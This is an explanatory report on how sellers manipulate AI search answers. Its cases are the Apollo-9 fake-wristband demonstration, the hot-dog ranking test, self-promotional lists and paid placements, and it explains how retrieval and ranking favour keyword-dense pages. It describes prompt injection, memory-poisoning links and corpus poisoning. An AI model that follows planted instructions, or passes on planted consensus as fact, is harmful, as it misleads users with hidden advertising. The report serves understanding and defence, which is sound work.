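# Content stuffing and keyword association attacks on AI search answers

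## What these attacks are and how AI search works

AI search answers a question by retrieving web pages and having a language model write a reply from them, usually with citations. ChatGPT's search mode, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity work this way, as do Doubao, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin in China. A seller who wants a product to appear in those replies can publish pages aimed at the software that retrieves them. *Content stuffing* means publishing large amounts of keyword-dense text so that AI search finds and uses it. A *keyword association attack* means repeating a theme and a product name together until systems that process the text link the two.

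Vendors advertise this kind of work openly. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one paid network across three Chinese publishing platforms and counted 1,985 accounts carrying 466,357 promotional articles. They inferred these totals from titles and posting patterns, and knew that only two of the articles were paid for, because they had ordered those two themselves for a fictitious company. The audience is large. By mid-2026 more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI services, and 76% of them said they used the services to answer questions. In March 2026 a Chinese national consumer-rights broadcast showed how a vendor had got major assistants to recommend the Apollo-9, a smart wristband that did not exist.

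### One question through the pipeline

The general design behind AI search is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). When a shopper asks, "Which smart wristband should I buy?", the model answers from documents fetched at the time of the question, as well as from what it learned in training.

The service may first decide whether to search. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) treats this decision as a separate stage, since a newly published page cannot affect the reply without a search. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to ten services and reported trigger rates from 80.8% for Google's AI answers to 100% for Grok and Perplexity.

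If the service does search, it rewrites the question into queries that suit a search engine. Google's guide for website owners describes one version of this, called "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at once. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The wristband question might lead to searches about battery life, heart-rate accuracy and the best wristbands under a certain price. The shopper never types or sees these queries, but a page that matches only one of them can still be used as evidence for the answer.

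Next, the *retriever* selects candidate pages from an index, a stored collection of pages that the search company gathered earlier. It cannot select a page outside the index. Many retrievers match words, and many also compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar content have embeddings that are close together, so a review headed "the most accurate band for tracking sleep" can match a query about sleep monitors even if the two share few words. A *reranker* then reorders the candidates and decides which ones the model reads. Because the model may read only a handful of pages, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* that entry to this small set largely determines a page's visibility.

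At the synthesis stage, the model writes the answer from the retrieved pages and what it learned in training. It has no first-hand experience of the products, and if three of five pages praise one brand, that agreement is part of the material it summarises. The service also attaches citations, which in the panel used by Liu and colleagues averaged 6.5 per question for Qwen and 52.2 for Grok. Citations are an imperfect guide to which pages influenced the answer, because services visit pages they never cite and cite pages that are barely reflected in the text. A cited page also may not support the claim it is attached to. Martinez cites a 2023 audit of four early services by Liu, Zhang and Liang, which found that 74.5% of citations supported the accompanying sentence.

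These stages multiply. For a page that can reach the answer only through retrieval,

P(cited) = P(retrieved) × P(cited, given that it was retrieved).

For example, if the retriever finds a page only 5% of the time, and the model cites that page in 60% of the cases where it receives it, the page is cited in 3% of answers. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), which introduces a test environment for the whole pipeline, points out that most experiments on influencing AI search measure only how often the model cites a page it receives. They give the model a fixed set of pages and skip the retrieval step, in which pages compete to be included.

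Content stuffing works mainly on the first factor. Ten articles that each answer a slightly different wristband question give the retriever ten chances to select one, and if several survive reranking, they displace rival pages. Keyword association works on both factors. A page that repeatedly places "sleep tracking" next to a brand name lies close to questions about sleep tracking, so the retriever is more likely to return it. During synthesis, several pages with the same pairing can look like independent sources.

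When Tang and colleagues asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three runs and named one brand the king. That brand is a client of the network they were studying, whose accounts had published 1,185 articles naming it since June 2024. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. This doesn't prove that the articles caused the wording, but the phrase is unusual enough that coincidence is unlikely.

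### From a list of links to one answer

Sellers were padding pages with search terms long before language models existed. Early search engines scored a page partly by how often it contained the words of the query, so a page that repeated "smart wristband" forty times could rank above a better one. Search companies responded by relying on other signals, such as links from other sites, and by demoting pages that repeated terms too often. Google's spam policies still forbid this practice, which they call *keyword stuffing*, and illustrate it with four sentences that each mention app store credit.

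Padding a single page seems to do little for it in AI search either. Aggarwal and colleagues, whose 2023 paper introduced the term *generative engine optimisation* (GEO), gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for a query, rewrote one of the five and measured that page's share of the answer, with more weight for passages near the top. By Martinez's account the average share was 19.3% for an unaltered page, 17.7% for a keyword-stuffed one and 27.2% for one with added quotations. (On a second measure, in which a language model judged how prominent the page was, stuffing scored slightly above the baseline, at 20.2%.)

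The model is old now, but the experiment's design limits the result more than the model's age does. The experiment gave the model all five pages and put all the keywords in one of them. It did not test a campaign that spreads keywords over hundreds of articles that each read normally.

AI search also changes what the shopper sees. In a list of links, a stuffed page took up one line, and the shopper could see its address, notice that the next result disagreed, and identify paid links by their label. In AI search, the system compares sources before the shopper sees anything. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026; roughly, "The contest over information behind an AI recommendation"), an investigation of the Chinese trade, describes advertising that merges into the sentences of the answer, so that users read it as the AI's own opinion. Users can still open the references, but several told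 the newspaper that they used to click on a few results and compare them, and now get a conclusion that has already been put together for them.

### Four things called "AI poisoning"

China's internet regulator has described malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning. Security researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks that differ widely in the access they need and how long they last.

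Content stuffing supplies **planted evidence**, which consists of ordinary pages on the open web that the model reads when it answers. These pages contain claims but no commands. Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told Beijing Youth Daily that "brainwashing" is the wrong description for most of these cases. He compared them to setting up a doctored reference room for the model to work in. The pages don't change the model itself, and they stop directly affecting new answers once the retriever stops returning them.

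**Corpus poisoning** means adding documents to the collection a RAG system searches in order to change its answers. In the standard experiments, the attacker writes directly to that collection, as an intruder might do with a company's internal help pages. PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues), the best-known demonstration, showed that a few inserted passages could make a system give an answer the attacker chose. A wristband seller can't write to the collection, so the seller has to publish a public page and hope that the search company's software collects it and ranks it well. Success rates from corpus-poisoning experiments leave out this step.

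**Prompt injection** means hiding instructions in a document so that the model follows them. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared hidden commands with hidden evidence. They put the text in the code of a web page, where a human visitor would not notice it, and tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Hidden commands led the models to recommend the attacker's product in 0.3% of tests on average, and invented evidence hidden the same way did so in 2.4%. Gemini-3-Flash alone accounts for more than half of the difference. Three planted results made to look like independent sources, with no hidden text, succeeded in 24.8% of tests, and they contained no commands for a defence to detect.

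Microsoft (2026) documented a commercial use of prompt injection under the potentially confusing name "AI Recommendation Poisoning". It starts with a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's web page. The button links to an AI assistant, and the link's address includes a prompt. When a visitor clicks, the assistant opens and runs the prompt, which contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants now have a memory that carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. If the instruction is saved there, later answers can be biased towards the company, even long after the user has forgotten the click.

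Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including one security vendor, and free software for adding such buttons was already available. These were attempts, and Microsoft does not give a success rate. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its Copilot assistant.

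For the wristband shopper, the two routes have little in common except their aim. A planted memory affects only the person who clicks, and that person can usually find it in the settings and delete it. A planted article needs no click and can reach anyone who asks a similar question, and the shopper has nothing to delete.

**Poisoned training data** acts earlier, while developers are building the model. Text in the training data can change the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, and this can affect answers even when the model doesn't search. Removing the original page does not undo the change. The same promotional article could in principle influence both a model that retrieves it in a search and a newer model trained on it, but evidence of one effect is not evidence of the other.

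### The attacker's powers and the disputed line

An attacker needs very little to run a stuffing campaign. Liu and colleagues define a minimal publisher as someone who registers accounts on public platforms by hand and posts through the normal interface, with no access to the index, the reranker, the model or its training data. A better-equipped operator buys tools that age accounts, coordinate posts and simulate readers' engagement. Using these tools may break the platforms' terms, but it still doesn't require access to any AI company's systems.

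Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not control government sites, universities or Wikipedia, but that the search engine returns at least one of the attacker's pages for the targeted queries. Their overall success rates, from 0.0% for Claude-Sonnet-4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini-3-Flash, therefore apply only when a planted page is returned. A real campaign's success rate would be the model's rate multiplied by the chance of that happening. As of July 2026, Martinez had found no technique with a stable effect on that chance across platforms. Experiments by Liu and colleagues, published in October, provide some evidence about it. Eight of the ten services cited posts about an invented concept within a week, but those posts had no competitors, as posts about wristbands would.

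Cheats and ordinary marketers both have these powers. A manufacturer uses them when it publishes an accurate specification sheet worded so that AI search will pick it up. GEO in the broad sense covers any effort, honest or deceptive, to make content appear in AI answers. Practitioners borrow the terms "white hat" and "black hat" from older search marketing to distinguish honest efforts from deceptive ones, but the criteria for applying these labels are disputed.

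Li and colleagues argue that optimisation and manipulation use the same mechanism but differ in intent. The pages they treat as attacks are faithful rewrites of the originals that add no falsehoods or hidden instructions. The rewrites do add statistics, citations and an authoritative tone, but good pages have these features too, so a filter that penalises them will also penalise good pages. Martinez would base the distinction on truthfulness, preserved meaning, disclosure and the absence of hidden instructions. By those criteria, many of the rewrites that Li and colleagues want to demote look acceptable, provided nobody has concealed who is behind them.

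Google's rule on "scaled content abuse" covers pages generated in bulk primarily to manipulate rankings and not to help users, and its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate AI responses. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates that clarification to 15 May and notes that it applied existing rules without adding any. The guide for website owners that Google (2026) announced the same month applies the rule to fan-out. Separate pages for every variation of a question break the rule if their main aim is to manipulate. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who spoke to Beijing Youth Daily, instead asks only whether the material contains false information, including false praise. China's Advertising Law also requires that readers be able to recognise an advertisement as one.

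A paid article that recommends a real wristband, gets every specification right and never mentions the payment passes Fu's test. How Google would classify it would depend on why it exists, which the text does not reveal, and under the Advertising Law the problem is the missing label. If forty such articles appear under forty names, Lian's point about evidence applies, because a single piece can look like routine promotion and only the whole batch shows that the articles serve one purpose. Even if every sentence is accurate, the batch can still mislead, because people and AI systems will take one paying client for forty separate opinions. This *false consensus*, apparent agreement among sources that share one origin, can't be detected by checking one page at a time. For content stuffing, then, disclosure and common origin are more useful criteria than the truth of individual claims.

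## How a campaign is planned, written and published

The Apollo-9 campaign was a small batch of this kind. One piece of software wrote all of its dozen or so articles, which seemed to come from experts, ranking sites and a customer. China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, showed the campaign on 15 March 2026 during its annual consumer-rights gala.

### The wristband that did not exist

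The programme showed two tests, which many retellings merge. The transcript, published as Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* (roughly, "3·15 Gala: AI models 'poisoned'?"), keeps them apart.

For the first test, an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System on a shopping site. He invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with features including "quantum-entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level battery life". He entered the features into the program and ticked an option for writing articles. The program soon produced more than ten promotional articles containing everything he had entered. It also made up customers who found the readings more accurate than they expected, and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry.

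When he clicked "publish", the program opened blogging accounts he had already set up, filled in the titles, text and pictures, and posted two of the articles. Two hours later he asked an AI model what the Apollo-9 wristband was like. The answer, based on an article he had posted that morning, repeated both invented phrases and concluded that the band suited older users and people interested in their health.

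The second test was harder. The insider said the best results take many articles written from varied angles, so that the model can check them against each other. He chose eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review", which the software posted over three days. He then asked for a smart health wristband recommendation without naming a product. Two AI models recommended the Apollo-9 and placed it near the top. A second version of the report, from CCTV News and published by Huanqiu as *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, gives the same counts and times.

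The difference between the two questions matters more than the difference in article counts. Before the test, no web page mentioned an Apollo-9 wristband, so a search for that name could hardly return anything except the insider's own articles. Researchers call this a *data void*, a question with few relevant pages, so a new page has little competition. The second question was not a data void, because many real companies publish pages about the wristbands they sell.

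Press accounts can blur this distinction. Cheng (2026) writes in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that reporters created the product and that two models began recommending it within hours of more than a dozen articles going up, which combines the speed of the first test with the result of the second. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, separates the first chatbot's answer from the recommendations three days later, but it describes the technique as embedding hidden instructions, while the transcript mentions only planted articles.

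Because the Apollo-9 wristband was invented, the models can't have recommended it because it was good or because it was in their training data, and a model that was merely guessing would not have come up with "black-hole-level battery life". The demonstration therefore shows that a handful of planted articles can be enough to get a product recommended, but not how often this works. CCTV did not name the models, and the transcript doesn't say how many the insider tried or how many times he asked each one, so we can't tell whether the broadcast left out models that ignored the wristband.

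Cheng reports that ByteDance said its Doubao assistant was unaffected by such systems. Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning capability of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement could be true even if Qwen had recommended the wristband, since a model can reason soundly from false pages.

Other tests had similar results, though they are reported in less detail. Some weeks before the gala, a reporter invented a smart cup called Quanjiade, which sounds like the Chinese for "all fake". Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026) (roughly, "GEO's reputation splits as AI search faces a crisis of trust") reports that several mainstream AI systems recommended the cup within hours, and that it acquired a false online price. The personal blog of aritang reports that a video creator successfully repeated the wristband test with another fake product the day after the broadcast. The same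 blog says that AI models now identify the Apollo-9 as a fabrication, and attributes this to news coverage replacing the planted articles as the main material on the subject.

### What the vendors said on camera

CCTV also filmed people who sell these services. One of them, Wang, said his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any AI platform. Another, Zhang, explained that the job was to supply a full enough chain of evidence, after which the model would cross-check the sources and put the client first of its own accord. A third, Cheng, pointed out that customers trust the answers because they don't know they are reading an advertisement. (He is not the China Daily reporter of the same surname.)

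Li, who runs the company behind Liqing, was the most candid. He said that everyone in GEO, including him, was "poisoning", and that clients wanted to do it while hoping their competitors would not. As examples, he described a firm that is first in Beijing and wants the AI to call it first in all of north China, and a firm that cannot improve its own position and wants to damage a rival's. He said his industry could do both.

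He also said large brands might pay because an AI answer has room for about five phone brands, ten at most, and many more exist. In his view, a manufacturer that may already spend over 100 million yuan a year on advertising could easily find a few million more. These statements are good evidence of what vendors sell and how they describe it to customers, but weak evidence that the product works, because the speakers were trying to sell it and Wang didn't say how many clients he had failed to get into AI answers.

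### From order to delivery

Liqing automates the writing and posting part of the job. In June 2026 Wang Dingtao, who follows the trade for a digital-culture industry association in Beijing, described the whole process to Beijing Youth Daily. The vendor and client first choose which AI platforms to target. They then draw up brand keywords, which contain the client's name, and generic keywords, which describe the product category. For a maker of blood-pressure monitors, a generic keyword might be "home blood-pressure monitor".

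The vendor expands these into longer phrases about performance, functions, technical specifications, uses and advantages, such as "blood-pressure monitor with a large display for elderly parents". These phrases resemble the questions people put to an AI system, and fewer pages compete for each one. The vendor then collects the client's existing material, including its website, press releases and company profile, and plans the articles and where to publish them. An employee of one vendor told the newspaper that the company uses paid news sites, which it believes influence the models more, and blogging accounts on large portals, which are cheaper and accept material that news sites reject.

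The vendor asks the AI systems about the product category before the campaign and again as the last step. If the brand was missing at first and later appears with the intended description, the vendor counts the job as delivered. Under some contracts, success also depends on whether the description is positive and whether the brand appears when the question is worded differently. When the brand doesn't appear, the vendor adjusts the articles and channels and tests again.

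A before-and-after comparison of this kind has no control, and AI answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose an assistant names a brand in 20% of its answers without any campaign. If the vendor asks once beforehand, there is an 80% chance that the brand will be absent. If the vendor asks ten times afterwards, the chance that the brand appears at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A client shown only the first screenshot and the best of the later ones would think the campaign had worked, even if it had no effect. Asking in many different ways reduces this problem, but only if the vendor asks equally often before and after and reports every answer. Even then, an update to the AI system or genuine news about the brand could have caused the change.

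Wang Dingtao says the keenest customers are small, new and second-tier brands. They can't afford advertising on the big platforms, and so little has been written about them that an AI system is unlikely to mention them unprompted. Sellers of health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics are also keen because their margins are high and their industries have few settled standards. In one case the newspaper reported, a little-known maker of baijiu, a Chinese spirit, had small websites publish articles that scored it above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of the country's most famous brands. Several AI platforms then listed it among the top ten.

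The newspaper found that the trade had continued after the gala, even though regulators have since made AI data poisoning a target of a clean-up campaign. Vendors that used to offer to "influence" the answers of AI models now offer "source management" and say they improve the "accuracy" with which models understand a brand. Wang Sheng, who runs the copyright department of the news site People's Daily Online, doubted that all this publishing works. He said AI companies clean, classify and weight pages after collecting them, so a poor promotional article may be treated as noise.

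### Why vendors keep publishing

Vendors usually sell a continuing service. Wang, the vendor on CCTV, said AI platforms update their algorithms every week, which changes the rankings and the pages they pick up, so his company has to keep feeding in new articles.

There is independent evidence that a page rarely keeps its place in AI answers. Makosiewicz (2026), in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)*, followed 34 pages promoting products of his employer, Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking search visibility. Between its first and last citation of a page for a given question, an assistant cited the page on only about one in three eligible days. In about a quarter of cases, it cited the page only once. Recent pages also do well. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, another Ahrefs study, found that 79.1% of 1,100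 recommendation lists used as sources by ChatGPT had been posted or updated that year.

None of this confirms the vendor's explanation. Makosiewicz's pages appeared and disappeared without anyone changing them, which would also happen if the assistants selected different pages on different days. If so, a new article might add another chance of selection, but it would not repair a loss caused by an update. Li's remark about five or ten places for phone brands suggests that rival campaigns could also push a client out. A vendor that bills by the month or quarter also has a reason to tell clients that the effect will fade if they stop paying.

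### One false page about hot dogs

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried something much smaller. Lily Ray, a search-marketing consultant, had told him that companies could change AI answers with a blog post. He wrote one on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at a made-up 2026 championship in South Dakota. He put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs, followed by some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to appear.

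Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Landymore's *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* reports that the answers sometimes added that the page might be a joke, so Germain edited it to say it was not satire, which seemed to help. Claude, made by Anthropic, did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Claude may have been more discerning or just slower to pick up the page. If Claude's search never returned the page, the test does not show how Claude would have judged it.

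Germain needed only one page, while the Apollo-9 test used eleven, but he had found an almost perfect data void. Nobody else was trying to answer the question his page answered, and Gizmodo found a flat line in Google's search statistics for the topic.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to imitate Germain's test by publishing an article that put herself first in a later contest, in Paris, but the AI system she was trying to fool still named Germain. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Pierre-Louis's interview for Scientific American, Germain suggests that his claim had more pages behind it by then: his own site, the BBC article (which repeated the claim in order to debunk it) and several blog posts. This is only one case and he was guessing at the cause, but it suggests that a competing page has trouble displacing even a made-up fact once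 other pages have repeated it. We know about this failure because the first test was famous, whereas failed attempts would normally go unreported.

The hot-dog answers didn't last. When Gizmodo later asked Google a similar question, the AI Overview said that no prominent technology journalist was known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT, when pressed, named Germain but called the claim misinformation. It is unclear whether the companies stepped in or the systems retrieved the news coverage. Germain had also written a page about traffic police who were expert hula-hoopers. When Pierre-Louis searched for them during the interview, Google's AI Overview described two officers Germain had invented as real people.

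### Lists that put their own publisher first

A company can do much the same thing without inventing anything. It publishes an article such as "The 10 best project-management tools" and ranks its own product first, above its competitors. Marketers call this a self-promotional list. The publisher's name is usually on the site, so its interest is visible, unlike in the Apollo-9 articles. However, Allsopp found that almost all such companies write about themselves in the third person, as if reviewing someone else's product.

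Allsopp collected ChatGPT's answers to 750 requests for recommendations of software, consumer products and agencies. Blog posts listing the "best" options made up 43.8% of the pages cited. In the Scientific American interview, Germain said that ChatGPT cites a company that ranked itself first in about 44% of cases. That overstates the finding, because Allsopp's figure also includes lists by independent publishers. ChatGPT cited a recommended company's own list in 34% of the software answers, 17.2% of the agency answers and 4% of the product answers. In Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, which is based on 232,000 citations, self-promotional lists made up about 11% of all citations and about 4% of ChatGPT's. These figures are compatible with Allsopp's because an answer can cite many pages, and he counts it if even one is such a list.

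An AI answer can cite a company's list without recommending the company. Ray (2026), in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, tracked 100 queries of the form "best [type of business software]" in Google's AI Overviews on three dates between April and June. Google cited 323 self-promotional lists, and in 224 cases (69%) the answer did not recommend the company that wrote the list. For "best LMS for selling courses" (an LMS is an online teaching platform), the answer repeatedly cited a list by Oasis LMS, which had ranked itself first, but recommended four of the competitors on that list.

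Ray believes Google has changed how it treats such lists. Her measurements start in April 2026, so they can't show that the share was lower before. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports a 30% month-on-month decline for these lists across AI search, but Peec AI sees no sign of systematic filtering. Everyone publishing these numbers sells marketing services or tools, and they count different things on different platforms.

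Makosiewicz's experiment is the strongest evidence on the tactic because it has a baseline. For six days in February 2026, he recorded how ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot answered a set of questions. Ahrefs then began publishing the pages, some about its new conference, Ahrefs Evolve, and others about its established software. By the end of May, he had collected 9,886 answers.

He looked at pairs of an assistant and a question where the brand never appeared during the baseline. The conference gained 72 new mentions in these pairs, and 82% of them came in answers that cited one of Ahrefs's own pages. Only 6% of the software's new mentions came with such a citation, since many other sites already discussed the software. The assistants differed widely. On one tracked question, Copilot named the conference in 39% of its answers in March and 65% in May, while ChatGPT never named it. 43%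 of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference didn't mention the conference, the same problem Ray found at Google.

Even this design has no comparison group, because Ahrefs did not follow a similar new conference for which nobody published pages. The citations make it likely that the pages caused many of the new mentions, but some might have appeared anyway, since other sites may cover a real conference more as its date approaches.

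### Paying for praise on other companies' sites

When a company publishes a list on its own website, readers can see who wrote it. Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, describes how Evan Bailyn's search-marketing firm, First Page Sage, avoids this. The firm has many little-known clients in crowded markets. To promote one of them, it puts what it calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients.

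If the client makes hot tubs, the statement might connect its name with the phrase "highest-rated for sciatica". A person with sciatica who asks ChatGPT for the best hot tub may then get that brand as the first answer. This is a very compact keyword association attack. Each of the ten sites carries little more than a phrase, and the sites look unrelated because readers never see the customer list that connects them. Bailyn says that assistants look for such superlatives because they assemble a narrative and not just a list of results.

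Bailyn also had a client that wanted ChatGPT to stop describing it as based in China. Major news organisations had already reported where the client came from, and Bailyn said his firm could not counter those reports. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Mims that a model is harder to influence on subjects it already has a lot of information about. Makosiewicz's results for the new conference and the established software are consistent with this, as is Notopoulos's failure.

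### Prices, market estimates and investors

Published prices vary widely. In *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, Lv cites a vendor that charged 3,600 yuan (about $520) per keyword per quarter and promised results within seven working days. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news outlet cited by the China Media Project, reported three-month subscriptions costing up to 32,800 yuan. KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?* gives a range from several thousand yuan to 100,000. It also reports that vendors typically place 40 to 50 articles before results appear, about four times as many as the Apollo-9 test used. Individual posts are cheaper. Li told CCTV that they cost tens of yuan each, and researchers at Fudan University spent $14 on a test purchase.

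Estimates of the size of the whole market differ too much to be of much use. Lv reports that iiMedia Research, a Chinese firm, valued the global GEO industry at $11.3 billion in 2025 and expects it to reach $29.2 billion in 2026 and $266.3 billion in 2030. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) cites a forecast from Global Info Research of 33% annual growth to $7.3 billion in 2031. That growth rate implies about $1.8 billion for 2026, roughly a sixteenth of iiMedia's figure.

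Estimates of the market's growth in China differ too. iiMedia puts it at 67% in 2025, while iResearch, quoted in Jiemian News' *In China, a new market is emerging to engineer AI's answers*, puts it at 215% in the year to the second quarter of 2025. The firms are probably counting different activities, since GEO can mean anything from planting fake reviews to tidying up a company's website.

Caixin's investigation, published in August 2026, describes a more expensive service for publicly listed companies. A leading GEO executive told Caixin that these companies, their public-relations firms and GEO vendors now meet before earnings announcements. The vendor first records how AI systems answer the questions investors are likely to ask. It then writes material that supports the company's preferred account of its results and posts it where the systems gather information. Some clients want to push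 down unfavourable coverage, and others want to plant damaging claims about competitors. The service costs about 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month.

Caixin Global reports that vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI system about a client's earnings will see the tailored version. Vendors probably can't verify this, because they can test the systems with their own questions but can't see other people's conversations, where the wording and results will differ. A client that paid and got nothing would also be unlikely to complain in public, because it would have to admit what it had tried to buy.

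## How keyword-dense pages get retrieved and ranked

An article can affect an AI answer only if the retriever selects it and the reranker keeps it. Search companies don't publish in detail how their systems do this, but researchers have built similar ones. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) describes a test pipeline meant to resemble a deployed AI search service. The pipeline cuts each page into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and scores each passage by word matching and embedding similarity, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. It then sends up to 50 passages to a reranker, which keeps 12 for the model. Keywords help a page at each of these steps, but in different ways.

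### Word matching

The usual formula for word matching is BM25, which Stephen Robertson and Hugo Zaragoza set out at length in 2009. It gives a page a score for each word of the query and adds the scores up:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- Q is the query, D is the page or passage, and the sum runs over every term q in the query.
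- f(q, D) is the number of times the term occurs in the page.
- |D| is the length of the page in words, and avgdl is the average length in the collection.
- k₁ controls how quickly repeated uses of a term lose their value. A common setting is 1.2.
- b, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the formula penalises long pages. A common setting is 0.75.
- IDF(q), the *inverse document frequency*, gives rare terms more weight. One common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the term.

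For a page of average length, |D| / avgdl is 1, so b has no effect. With k₁ = 1.2, each term's IDF is then multiplied by 2.2f / (f + 1.2). One use of "wristband" gives a factor of 2.2 / 2.2 = 1.00, three uses give 6.6 / 4.2 = 1.57, and ten give 22 / 11.2 = 1.96. The factor stays below 2.2 however often the word appears. Forty uses give 2.14, only slightly more than ten.

Padding also makes a page longer, which lowers its score. If b is 0.75, ten uses give 1.82 on a page twice the average length, compared with 1.96 on a page of average length. A single use gives 1.26 on a page half the average length.

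Matching more of the query's terms raises a page's score much more than repeating one term. Suppose the query is "wristband sleep tracking battery" and the four terms have equal IDF. A page that uses "wristband" ten times and none of the other words gets a total factor of 1.96, while a page that uses each word once gets 4.00. Adding an eleventh "wristband" to the first page would raise its total by about 0.02, while adding "sleep" once would raise it by 1.00.

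Publishing more pages continues to help because each new page can take another place in the results, and a keyword's first use counts in full on each one. A single page takes only one place in a list of pages, however high it scores, though a long page can take several in a system that ranks passages. Vendors who expand "home blood-pressure monitor" into dozens of longer phrases can therefore benefit under BM25, although production search engines also filter spam and near-copies, which BM25 by itself does not.

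### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Word matching fails when a page says "fitness tracker" and the shopper typed "wristband". A *dense retriever* handles this by comparing embeddings, each several hundred numbers long. A neural network called an encoder computes them for the passages ahead of time, and for the question when it arrives. The retriever then returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. A standard measure is cosine similarity:

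cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

q and d are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The retriever computes their dot product, q · d, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In a toy example where embeddings have only two numbers, the question is (0.8, 0.6). A passage at (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a passage at (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.6, so the retriever ranks the first passage higher. Real embeddings work the same way, but nobody can say what most of the individual numbers stand for.

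If a passage opens with a question such as "Which smart wristband is best for tracking sleep?", a good part of its embedding comes from those words, so it lies close to the embeddings of users' questions on the subject. Honest websites also include such questions in their FAQs.

Passage length also matters. An embedding has the same number of entries whether it represents one sentence or thirty, so the embedding of a long passage mixes the sentence that answers the question with everything else. The embedding of a one-sentence plug represents only that sentence.

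### What dense retrievers favour

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured these effects one at a time. They took individual facts that annotators had marked in Wikipedia articles and turned them into questions such as "When was Seyhun born?" For each test, they made 250 pairs of documents that differed in one respect and checked which document in each pair was scored higher by each of six dense retrievers.

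The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that matched the question's wording literally. When the question contained "Seyhun", a document that also used "Seyhun" scored higher than the same document with the name written "Houshang Seyhoun". Short passages also scored higher, so a sentence with the answer did better alone than when the rest of the article followed it. Documents with the answer at the start scored higher too. Repeating the name from the question raised the score, but less than the other three factors did. Fayyaz and colleagues separately examined 60 retrieval failures and linked 33 to long documents and six to repetition.

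These comparisons show that the preferences are consistent, but not how many places a page would gain in a real ranking, because Fayyaz and colleagues report a statistic that divides the average score difference by its uncertainty.

One test combined several biases. One document repeated the name from the question and then gave a sentence about it that did not contain the answer. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, this document gave the title three times and said that the game had received mixed reviews. The other document contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The six retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of pairs. ColBERT and ReasonIR-8B, which are more elaborate systems, did so in 7.6% and 8.0%.

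Fayyaz and colleagues then added a false answer to the first document, naming Electronic Arts as the publisher instead of Ubisoft. Five of the six dense retrievers ranked this version higher in every pair. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it received the document with the true answer. The models did worse with the false document than with no document.

The test favors pages that merely resemble the question, though. The losing document about *Assassin's Creed Unity* began with several lines about a town in Nigeria. A planted article about wristbands competes with other articles about wristbands, most of which stay on the subject. The result shows that a retriever can rank a page that merely resembles the question above one that answers it, but the percentages don't carry over to the open web.

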